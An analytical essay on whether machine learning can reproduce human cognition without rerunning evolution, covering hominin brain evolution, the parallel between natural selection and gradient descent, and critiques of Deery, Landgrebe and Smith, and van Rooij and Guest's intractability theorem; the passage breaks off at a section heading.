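# Can Machine Learning Compress Human Evolution? The Argument That Human Cognition Cannot Be Rebuilt, and the Replies

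## Human evolution, machine learning and what compression would mean

Human cognition evolved through natural selection, in which heritable differences in survival and reproduction change a population over generations. Animals have had nervous systems for roughly 600 million years, and the genus *Homo*, which includes living humans and their closest extinct relatives, is more than two million years old. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, and its training runs last days or months. Does the time it took the human mind to evolve show whether people can build one?

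Some researchers think machine learning more or less compresses human evolution, while one group claims a mathematical proof that engineers cannot reproduce human cognition in any realistic time. Others reply that evolution produced human cognition without foresight, so a directed process should do it sooner, or that a machine can learn from what humans have produced without repeating their evolution. The sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "compressing evolution" and "a human mind".

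### How long it took

A hominin is any member of the human lineage since its split from the chimpanzee lineage. (Older writing says "hominid", which now also covers the great apes.) Fossil skulls provide brain volumes for most hominin species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles the averages in this timeline.

| Event | Million years ago | Mean brain volume |
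| --- | --- | --- |
| First nervous systems | about 600 | no brain, only a diffuse net of nerves |
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | about 8 | 405 ml in living chimpanzees |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, the oldest proposed hominin | about 7 | 360–370 ml (one skull) |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the "Lucy" skeleton | 3.9–3.0 | 446 ml |
| Oldest reported fossils of *Homo* | about 2.8 | unknown |
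| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.65 | 609 ml |
| *Homo erectus* | from about 2.0 | 959 ml (Java and China) |
| *Homo sapiens* | from over 0.3 | 1,499 ml in Pleistocene fossils, 1,330 ml today |

Several of these dates are uncertain. *Five Breakthroughs* gives 600 million years as the prevailing view for the first neurons. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, calls the timing contested and argues for the late part of the Ediacaran, a geological period that ended about 539 million years ago, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*. The date of the chimpanzee split is even less certain. Textbooks usually put it at 7 to 5 or 6 to 4 million years ago. d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026), in *Parting ways*, collected 202 molecular estimates, which ranged from 1.3 to 14 million years, and pooled the genome-based ones to get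 8.0 million. Before pooling, they excluded estimates younger than 4.4 million years because widely accepted hominin fossils are that old, so the pooled figure depends on fossils as well as DNA. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, date *H. sapiens* in Africa to over 300,000 years ago.

The familiar figure of 2.4 million years for the age of the human genus is based on the earliest *Homo habilis*, a species named in 1964. Researchers have since found older *Homo* fossils. A jawbone from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia is between 2.8 and 2.75 million years old, according to Williams, in *Oldest Homo Remains Yet Found*. Boston University's *Joshua Robinson co-author on a Nature article* (2025) reports further *Homo* fossils from the same area, 2.78 and 2.59 million years old, that are too fragmentary to assign to any species. But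 *H. habilis* may not belong in *Homo*. Live Science's *Homo habilis is the earliest named human. But is it even human?* covers a skeleton with long, ape-like arms that researchers described in 2026, and quotes anthropologists who disagree about whether to move the species to another genus. If *H. habilis* and the older fossils were all excluded, the genus would begin about 2.0 million years ago with *H. erectus*. In Cadena 3's *Descubren fósiles de Homo erectus 200,000 años antes de lo previsto*, the researcher Jesse Martin calls *H. erectus* the first species that his colleagues agree belongs in *Homo*.

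Which fossil sets the starting date hardly matters to whether anyone can rebuild the mind. Nervous systems have existed for 600 million years, and 2.4 million years is 0.4% of that; the rival dates would make it 0.3% or 0.5%. The earlier 99.6% matters much more, because anyone who starts counting 2.4 million years ago assumes an animal with working eyes, hands, memory and social life, and a brain already 50% larger than a chimpanzee's. Anyone who wants to begin without such an animal has to count from much further back.

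The number of years also doesn't measure how much work selection did. Tattersall and colleagues put hominin brain volume at about 370 ml in *Sahelanthropus* and about the same in *Australopithecus anamensis*, nearly three million years later. Stone tools appeared without any matching rise in brain size. Brains then grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, including the Neanderthals, whose average of 1,415 ml was larger than that of living humans. Tattersall and colleagues infer that modern cognition departed from this growth trend through a late change in how brains handled symbols, probably set off by the invention of language. That inference goes well beyond what skulls can establish, and they concede that casts of the braincase reveal almost nothing about brain function. But if they are even partly right, most of the 2.4 million years went into something other than the abilities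 people now hope to build.

### Selection and gradient descent

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and variants that leave unequal numbers of offspring. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping for how a population's average changes:

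Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the value of a trait, θ̄ is its population average, and w is relative fitness, scaled to average 1 across the population. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. The last term is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by fitness.

Suppose that half of a population has the value 1 and half the value 3, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2, and that offspring copy their parents exactly, which makes the last term zero. The covariance is 0.2, so the average moves from 2 to 2.2 in one generation. The covariance equals the slope of fitness against the trait (0.2 per unit) times the variance of the trait (1), so without variance the average would not move, however steep the slope.

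Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, also takes small steps along a slope. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. In each round of training the program makes a prediction, measures the error, computes how each parameter affects that error (the gradient), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

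L is the error and η is the step size. For example, a model with a single parameter θ might predict 2θ where the right answer is 6. If the error is the squared difference, then at θ = 2 the error is 4 and its slope is −8. A step size of 0.025 moves the parameter to 2.2, and the error falls to 2.56.

Natural selection and gradient descent both compute an update by multiplying a slope by a scale. Frank generalises this to Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where f is the force (the slope), M is a metric that rescales the step, b is a bias such as momentum, and ξ is noise. M comes from the variation in the population in natural selection, but is a constant in plain gradient descent.

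Frank says that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and the Price equation holds for any change in an average, fast or slow. So we can't infer from the similarity between selection and gradient descent how many steps either one needs. That depends on how each gets its slope. Selection estimates it from who survives and reproduces across a whole population. Gradient descent calculates it at a single point, for all parameters at once, but only where there is a formula to differentiate.

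Evolution and machine learning also differ in their supply of variation. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) treats the random starting weights of a large network as a pool of variants, and gradient descent as amplifying the useful ones. Nothing refills that pool, whereas mutation keeps supplying a population with new variants. The paper also claims that a trained network cannot take in new variation without disrupting what it has learned. This seems too strong, since engineers routinely train finished networks further and manage the risk of disruption. The two processes differ more plainly in their targets. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, and intelligence only where it helps with that, while an engineer can choose what the training error measures.

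### A loop around a loop

Individual animals also learn. Experience changes the connections in an animal's brain, but its offspring inherit its genes, not those changes. Evolution is therefore an outer loop in which each iteration contains whole lifetimes of learning. What an animal learns affects the next generation's genes only by changing which animals reproduce.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, built a small version of this arrangement. They briefly trained each neural network in a population by gradient descent and scored the results. They then bred the next generation from the best performers by adding random noise to the parents' weights from before training, so descendants inherited no learned weights. One task was to associate items with their attributes, in a data set where the items fall into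 groups such as plants and animals, birds and fish. After 4,000 generations, the untrained networks were no better at this task than the first generation had been, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network without that ancestry.

Selection had given them an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. Every learner that generalises has one. For example, infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4, 6, and a learner that expects 8 next already prefers simple ones.

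The 148 passes behind the tenfold saving cover only the last lifetime. They leave out the 4,000 generations, each with its own rounds of training. Comparisons between children and machines have the same problem. A child learns from few examples with a brain that selection has already shaped, while a network that starts from random weights has to get almost everything from its training data. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) points out that machine learning also has an outer loop, in which people try out different settings around each training run. It is therefore far from obvious whether a training run of some months should be compared with a childhood, 2.4 million years, or some mixture of the two.

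### Three meanings of "compress"

Compression can mean rerunning evolution on a computer, simulating variation and selection until intelligence appears. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes a small example. A simulated evolutionary process adjusts a network's innate wiring and the rules by which its connections change, and each simulated life consists of 400 trials of 50 time steps, or 20,000 steps. The process also resembles gradient descent, because it estimates the gradient by combining mutations weighted by how well each did. A computer may run such a life quickly, but it still has to run every step. Rerunning evolution this way takes less calendar time but not necessarily fewer generations. At 25 years per generation, 2.4 million years is only about 96,000 generations, which is a manageable number. The main difficulty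 is the amount of computation needed to simulate each generation, and estimates of that amount differ enormously.

Design would not require repeating evolutionary history. Engineers would work out what human cognition consists of and build it to specification, so the length of the evolutionary record would not in itself be an obstacle. Success would depend on whether anyone can understand human cognition well enough. Copying is an intermediate case. Midler and Pan Vazquez cite a study that transferred the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* into a simulated worm, where the biological connection strengths proved a good starting point for learning to swim. The researchers did not need to know why evolution had produced that wiring. However, a human brain has tens of billions of neurons, compared with the worm's 302.

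The remaining possibility is to learn what evolution produced from data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict text, most of it written by humans. Those writers had evolved brains, and their text carries traces of how they think, so a model might learn much of what evolution produced without repeating the process. It is unclear whether the traces contain enough information, and whether any method could extract the thinking from them with feasible resources.

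An objection to one of these routes may not apply to the others. An estimate that a rerun would take impossibly large resources has no bearing on learning from text. A proof that learning from data is intractable (possible in principle, but only with resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the input) would not rule out design or reruns unless it covered them too. Ignorance of how the brain works is a serious obstacle to design, but natural selection evidently produced brains without anyone understanding them.

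### Human-level and human-like

The goal is also ambiguous between human-level and human-like AI. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, by whatever internal means. Human-like AI behaves as humans do across situations, including making the same kinds of errors. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic, but it isn't human-like because it doesn't make mistakes people make, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

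Midler and Pan Vazquez measured this gap in a very simple setting. They trained one network with an evolutionary algorithm and another with gradient descent to balance a pole on a moving platform. Both scored the same, keeping the pole upright for the full 1,000 time steps. The researchers then gave each network 10,000 sampled situations. The networks agreed on whether to push left or right far more often than chance, but the overall pattern of their responses differed significantly.

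Writers on AI often confuse the two goals. Seitz (2024), a sceptic, lists as science fiction the claims that computers will become conscious, have a "theory of mind" (a grasp of what others believe and want), think and reason, and become more intelligent than humans. But a machine might outperform people without being conscious, so evidence against one of these claims does not automatically count against the others. Optimists can make the same mistake. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, review evidence against a sharp divide between human and artificial cognition, but such parallels bear far more on whether machines think like humans than on whether they match human ability.

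A fully human-like system would also be human-level, because a system that behaved as people do in every situation would perform as well as they do. But a system could perform as well as people without behaving as they do. A proof that nobody can build human-like AI would therefore not rule out human-level AI, and a machine that outscored people on every test would not refute the proof.

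## The argument that evolved cognition cannot be rebuilt by design

One case against building a human mind starts from the mind's history:

1. Long selection for survival and reproduction shaped human cognition.
2. Anything like human cognition needs that shaping, or an equivalent.
3. Engineers can supply neither.
4. Therefore engineers cannot build anything like human cognition.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and hardly anyone in this debate disputes that selection shaped human cognition. It is harder to say whether anything like human cognition needs that shaping, because "needs" has two readings. It could mean that no other process would produce a system that works as the human mind does. Or it could mean that the history is part of what makes something a mind, so that a perfect copy of a human brain, assembled yesterday, would still lack something. Some philosophers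 defend a view of this kind. Teleosemantic theories, for example, hold that what a mental state represents depends on what past selection favoured it for. But the copy would still behave like the original, answering questions and proving theorems just as well. So anyone who wants to show that engineers can't match human performance has to argue that no other process would work.

### Represent evolution or replicate it

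Oisin Deery, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, comes closest to defending the argument in this form. In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, an abstract in the Cognitive Science Society's proceedings, Deery (2020) argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence and are the proper measure of it. No such needs shape an artificial system, so engineers must supply a substitute. They can either explicitly represent what evolution provides or replicate it, and Deery thinks it is unclear how to do either. He applies this dilemma to classical AI, in which programmers write symbols and rules, to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, and to combinations of the two.

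To represent an animal's wariness of cliff edges explicitly, a programmer would have to write down what an edge looks like, how bad a fall is, and how much risk some food on the ledge is worth, then do the same for every other danger the animal might meet. To replicate the wariness, the programmer could put a population of simulated animals into a world with cliffs and breed from the survivors. This avoids the long list, but it works only if the simulated world contains enough of what made caution useful in the real one.

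Deery's wording is more cautious than the numbered argument. He says that we cannot provide an equivalent, but he concludes only that we cannot "currently" build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way evolved animals are, and he calls the way forward unclear. Not knowing how to do something is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever do it. His conclusion also concerns human-like AI more than human-level AI, because it is about the way a system is intelligent.

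Language models are an awkward case for the dilemma. They learned from human text, without anyone writing down what evolution provides or rerunning evolution. If training on such text counts as replicating an equivalent of evolution, then engineers already have a method, and the question is how much of human cognition it can reproduce. If it doesn't count, Deery has left out an option.

Engineers can also supply small-scale equivalents of evolved traits, as Midler and Pan Vazquez did when they bred networks to learn quickly. Those networks are far from a human mind, but Deery still needs to say which evolved traits engineers can't reproduce, and why.

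His use of survival as the measure of intelligence is also open to question. Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, argue that current conceptions of intelligence are anthropocentric and that AI systems may think very differently from people. Survival may be the right measure for a crow, but it does not help us assess a machine that designs good medicines and has no survival needs.

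### A brain that mathematics cannot model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that human-level AI will always be impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. They claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They argue that nobody can build such a model because the brain is a complex system. They extend the claim down to the intelligence of crows.

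Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, use "complex" in a technical sense, which they explain by contrast with "logic systems" such as a working steam engine. A fixed list of variables describes the engine. It is ergodic, meaning that over a long enough period it spends predictable shares of its time in each of its possible states. It also works the same way in any surroundings. A complex system has none of these properties. It gains new variables, as when a child learns to swim. No one can derive a lasting law from watching children in a playground, however long they watch. A complex system's behaviour also changes with its surroundings, as when a housefly becomes erratic behind a window pane.

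Training fits a machine learning model to a sample, and the model can be trusted on new cases only if they resemble that sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that data from a complex system are never representative of what it will do next. They imagine a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. Any training set, however large, will lack some combinations of this kind.

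Landgrebe and Smith also consider whether intelligence could evolve inside a computer without being designed. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it too. They reply that evolution and human activity are not equivalent, because evolution had no plan. In their account, every organism has a drive to survive and reproduce, and this drive led to intelligence through an immense series of events, almost all of them due to chance. They argue that engineers don't know how to build this drive and can't mimic evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. Hawley (2022), reviewing their book in *The Robots Are Coming*, reports that it makes the same objection and gives an example. More than 100,000 biomolecules interact inside an archaeum, a very simple single-celled organism, and Landgrebe and Smith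 hold that nobody can model even this well enough to predict how it functions.

The argument seems mistaken about the drive to survive. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but not individuals that want to survive. The networks that Midler and Pan Vazquez bred had no urge to live; a program scored them and copied the best. Chance also explains only part of evolution, because selection does not keep chance mutations at random.

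The point about evolutionary pressure is stronger. Rivals, prey, parasites, weather and other people helped shape the human mind. No simulation contains all of these pressures, but nobody knows how many it would need.

But Landgrebe and Smith undercut the argument from history when they say that intelligent life is less complex than evolution, so that emulating intelligence would be "much easier than emulating evolution en bloc". If that is right, a failure to reproduce evolution is little evidence that engineers could not build intelligence directly, so their case has to rest on the claim about mathematical models.

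In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at the same university, disputes that claim on two points. He first denies that anyone has to emulate a brain, since the goal is something functionally equivalent to it. In his terms, one system simulates another if it produces the same output from the same input, by whatever method, and emulates it if it also works the same way inside. For example, two programs might both put a list of names into alphabetical order, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by sorting each half and merging the halves. The programs simulate each other without either emulating the other. Human-level AI needs only simulation, and not of any particular person, because human abilities cover a range and a machine only has to fall within it. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that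 the only way to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

I think this reply succeeds against the premise that emulation is the only way, though Landgrebe and Smith say they considered and rejected the alternatives. It doesn't answer their point about samples, which applies to any model that learns from data, whether or not it copies a brain. Their book defines human-level AI as AI that copes with the world about as adequately as people do, so they don't obviously demand perfection.

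Rapaport also replies that people cope with the same world using incomplete models. A hot-air balloonist doesn't track the atoms in the balloon, and would fly worse if she tried. Likewise, a child learns to cope from only a finite and unrepresentative sample of experience, so the lack of a representative sample cannot be enough to make coping impossible. Landgrebe and Smith could say that brains have some way of coping that computers lack, but they would need an argument for that difference, since the mathematics of sampling doesn't provide one.

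Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". He distinguishes between having no known method for modelling complex systems and there being no such method to find. Landgrebe and Smith claim that there is none to find, and they cite the halting problem as a model of mathematical impossibility. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish, by showing that assuming such an algorithm exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in Landgrebe and Smith's book. They argue that each existing technique fails, and appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that nothing better will come. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

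Some of the predictions also now look wrong. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2021 that machines cannot learn to hold real conversations from recorded ones. In their book they added that nobody could begin to collect enough data to train a network whose responses would suit any whole conversation. Rapaport grants in a note that ChatGPT arguably produces such responses already, although he denies that it understands them. Landgrebe and Smith also included downtown San Francisco in their example of traffic that no training data could cover, and driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers there. Landgrebe and Smith can still point out that these machines sometimes fail in ways no person would. But the machines work among many complex systems without a full model of any of them.

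### Hours, months or years

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, argue against using AI systems as substitutes for human participants in psychology. They say that human capacities such as reasoning, communication and planning can handle an unbounded variety of situations, and that approximating these capacities by machine learning takes resources that grow prohibitively as the situations become more complex. Yet engineers make every AI system in "hours, months, or years—not millennia or eons". Van Rooij and Guest conclude that no existing system can realistically have these capacities.

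The "eons" in this argument come from a theorem that van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published in 2024, according to which learning human cognition from data is intractable. Without the theorem, the contrast between a few months of training and millions of years of selection would show nothing, since a computer can do in a second sums that would take a person centuries.

The theorem also can't limit every process that takes less than eons. Van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. The sun has roughly five billion years left, and evolution produced human brains within about an eighth of that time after nervous systems first appeared. So either evolution had far more resources per year than engineers will ever have, or it didn't face the problem the theorem describes.

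Van Rooij and Guest agree with Landgrebe and Smith that human-level AI is out of reach, but disagree with them on the basic question. Van Rooij and Guest allow that a computational theory might explain human cognition and deny only that anyone can feasibly remake it, whereas Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind. Finding one argument convincing is no particular reason to accept the other.

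In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says the best that companies can hope for is a "decoy" that may look impressive and trick people into thinking it can act like a human. An essay from Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, takes the opposite view. Its author draws on the book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) and objects to critics who hold that a model can only be an imitation of an intelligent entity, no matter what it does.

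Van Rooij and Guest say that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, will expose a decoy. But on their argument, a system that passed every test would still be a decoy if engineers had made it in a few months. They can therefore count failed tests as support for their view, but it is hard to see how any test result could count against it. Their argument about psychology is stronger. Guest notes that people compiled tables that predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. A model might similarly predict what people will say without working as people do, which would make it a poor substitute for a human participant however well it scored.

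### Do elapsed years measure difficulty?

Writers often appeal to time even when they don't build an argument on it. Landgrebe and Smith quote the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who describes human intelligence and judgement as "honed over millennia" and therefore of a different order from what machines achieve. But the number of years something took to develop is a bad measure of how hard it is to make.

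One reason is that selection has to wait for each generation to reproduce. A change that needs 1,000 generations would take humans 25,000 years, at 25 years per generation. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes get through the same number of generations in two weeks. Almost all of the difference comes from how long humans take to grow up.

Another reason is that evolution was not directed toward producing intelligence. Early hominin brains may have stayed the same size for so long because a larger brain wasn't worth the extra food, rather than because it was hard to evolve. In that case, the delay is no evidence of difficulty. People can also build things that evolution has not produced. No animal has evolved wheels on an axle in some 600 million years, but people have been making them for more than 5,000 years.

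The time human cognition took to evolve would be better evidence of its difficulty if we knew that selection had favoured it steadily throughout. A trait that took millions of years under constant, strong pressure would probably be hard to produce, at least by selection, but nobody knows that the pressure was constant or strong. Even if it was, the number of years doesn't account for how many individuals lived at once, each of them another trial.

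### Moravec's paradox

The age of an ability may still be a rough guide to how hard it is to engineer, as the roboticist Hans Moravec thought. In the 1980s he observed that computers could play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but nobody could give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox, because people find the tests hard and seeing easy. Moravec argued that selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they are highly developed and feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are still rather bad at it.

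If this is right, it counts against the argument from hominin history. The abilities that hominins added are the youngest, so they should be the easiest to engineer, and the hard part would be what humans share with other animals. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, drew this conclusion in 1991. He noted that reasoning and language came late in the history of life, and suggested that both are fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to the world.

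Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of basic intelligence from the same paper by Brooks, but they draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. On this definition, an intelligent machine must be able to move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to maintain its life and reproduce. No machine can do this even at the level of an insect, they argue, so mammalian and human intelligence are out of reach too. This inference works only if a machine must acquire abilities in a fixed order, starting with the most basic. Evidently it doesn't have to, since DeepMind's program AlphaGo outperformed people at the board game Go without being able to pick up a stone. Landgrebe and Smith call this a stunning achievement, but a narrow one, in a confined setting with fixed rules. Still, AlphaGo outperformed people without being intelligent in their sense, so we cannot tell from their definition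 alone whether a machine might also outperform people at law or mathematics.

Optimists shouldn't rely too heavily on Moravec either. Language evolved recently, yet programmers failed for decades to reproduce it. Recognising objects by sight is an ancient skill, yet machine learning has made great progress on it. Whether programmers could put a skill into words seems to explain the original pattern better than the skill's age does. People can state the rules of chess but not how they recognise their mother's face, so skills like face recognition were hard to program by hand. Once engineers turned to training on examples, the supply of examples mattered more. Photographs and text are plentiful, while records of touch and balance are scarce.

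The hominin additions to cognition evolved to work with much older abilities, not as a separate module that engineers could copy on its own. Someone who works out whether a plank will bear her weight, for example, uses a sense of space and force far older than the genus *Homo*. Engineers need only a formula for the strength of wood to get the right answer about the plank, but to reproduce the way she reasons, they might have to reproduce much of that older equipment too.

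## The proof that learning human cognition from data is intractable

Engineers might avoid reproducing each of those older abilities separately by training a machine on records of human behaviour, which reflect them all. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no feasible method can learn human cognition from such data. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build human-like AI under ideal conditions. The theorem is the source of the "eons" in van Rooij and Guest's later argument.

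### Intractable problems

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the input gets longer. If the input is n bits long, a method that takes n³ steps runs in polynomial time, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not. The table compares them on a computer that runs 10¹⁸ steps per second, about as fast as today's largest supercomputers.

| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
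| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 second |
| 80 | 512,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 120 | 1,728,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 42 billion years |

The n³ method would finish every row in less than two trillionths of a second. Even a computer a thousand times faster would let the 2ⁿ method handle inputs only ten bits longer in the same time.

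A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares such problems to a large jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also provide one for every problem in NP. *Computational Complexity* gives the example of deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two territories with a common border match. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

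### Dr. Ingenia's task

Ingenia collects examples of what people do in different situations and uses them to find an algorithm that behaves in a similar way. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

- s is a situation, encoded as a string of n bits, so n limits how complex a situation can be.
- b is a behaviour, encoded as a string of m bits. B is the set of all such strings, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that people might display in situation s.
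- D is the distribution that supplies the pairs (s, b). It fixes how often each situation comes up and what people do in it.
- A is the algorithm that Ingenia is looking for, and A(s) is its behaviour in situation s.
- K is the greatest length that the program for A may have, and represents the computer memory available.

Ingenia has to find a program of length K or less that satisfies this condition for situations sampled from D:

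Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the algorithm does something a person might do. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the share of all behaviours that are human-like, which is how often a random guess would succeed. The algorithm has to beat guessing by a margin of ε(n), and Ingenia only needs to find such an algorithm with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

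Suppose that behaviours are 20 bits long, which allows about a million of them, and that 1,000 would be human-like in any given situation. A random guess then succeeds 0.1% of the time. An algorithm that succeeded 2% of the time would meet the condition, provided its advantage didn't shrink too quickly as n grew, even though it would fail to act like a person 98% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier for Ingenia than it is for real engineers in five ways:

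1. Ingenia can sample situations and behaviours at random and without bias.
2. The data contain no noise, errors or contamination.
3. Ingenia may use any method at all, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
4. The method needs only a small chance of success, and the algorithm only has to match human behaviour slightly better than chance.
5. An algorithm that meets this low standard definitely exists.

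The last of these follows from computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, which they accept for the sake of argument. If an algorithm generates human behaviour, that algorithm is a solution. They also grant that every candidate algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty must come from finding the right program rather than from human thought being slow to compute.

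Real engineers have much worse data than Ingenia, such as text from the internet with little record of the situations in which people wrote it. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore argue that if Ingenia's task is intractable, theirs must be at least as hard.

### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

The proof borrows its hard problem from the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. In Perfect-vs-Chance, as van Rooij and colleagues restate it, a source supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. There is also a size limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true:

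- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size k or less predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size k or less, however slow, is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)) of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

In the Chance case, the excess over one half is tiny for large n. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁰.

Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the Perfect case from the Chance case is intractable. Even when a program exists that predicts the pairs perfectly, they may look like coin tosses until somebody finds that program. Encryption relies on the same effect, since a short program can produce a message that looks random to anyone without the key.

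Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that some fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give M the pairs, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour, and K equal to k.
2. M returns a program. Test it on fresh pairs and count how often it is right.
3. Do this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer "Perfect". Otherwise answer "Chance".

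In the Perfect case, a suitable program exists, so each run of M has at least a δ(n) chance of finding one that beats guessing. In the Chance case, no program of the permitted size beats guessing by a detectable margin, so M can't return one. For example, if M succeeds in 1% of runs and the programs it finds in those runs are right 51% of the time, 500 runs have a more than 99% chance of including at least one success. Testing each of the 500 programs on about 250,000 fresh pairs is enough to reliably distinguish 51% from 50%. Because δ(n) and ε(n) shrink no faster than 1/n^d, the number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n. A fast M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast M exists.

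The contradiction depends on an unproven assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The procedure uses random samples and has a small chance of giving the wrong answer. Problems that such procedures can solve in polynomial time form a class called BPP, and lecture slides from the University of Oxford's *Computational Complexity* (2019) describe these problems as in a sense solvable in practice. If every NP problem were in BPP, a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance would not be a contradiction. The assumption is reasonable because computer scientists generally expect the hardest NP problems to lie outside BPP.

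The proof concerns computing time far more than data. Van Rooij and colleagues write that both time and the number of samples would become astronomical, but in the yes-or-no cases that the proof uses, a modest number of samples contains enough information. Suppose that K is 1,000 bits and that a perfect program exists. A program that is right only half the time has a 1 in 2 chance of matching each example, so a little over 1,000 examples would almost certainly rule out every such program. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs to test. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the shortage of good training data fits their result, but that shortage is a different problem from the one in the proof.

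### What the theorem would imply

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity such as language or perception. They therefore call existing systems decoys. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could model each capacity quickly and combine the models quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

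Some of these conclusions would be too strong even if the theorem applied to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues say that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", and off by light-years. But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be very accurate. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, and a system that handled 99% of them correctly would still fail in more than 10²⁸.

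Their argument against calling human-level AI inevitable has a similar gap. They say the claim requires a fast procedure that provably finds the desired system, and no one has one. That's a fair reply to anyone who claims certainty. But a drug company can't prove in advance that it will find a treatment, and that is no reason to think it won't.

The theorem also concerns human-like AI, although van Rooij and colleagues extend it to human-level AI. In the theorem, an algorithm succeeds in a situation only if it does something a person might do, so a machine that solved an engineering problem in a way no person would think of could count as a failure.

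### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

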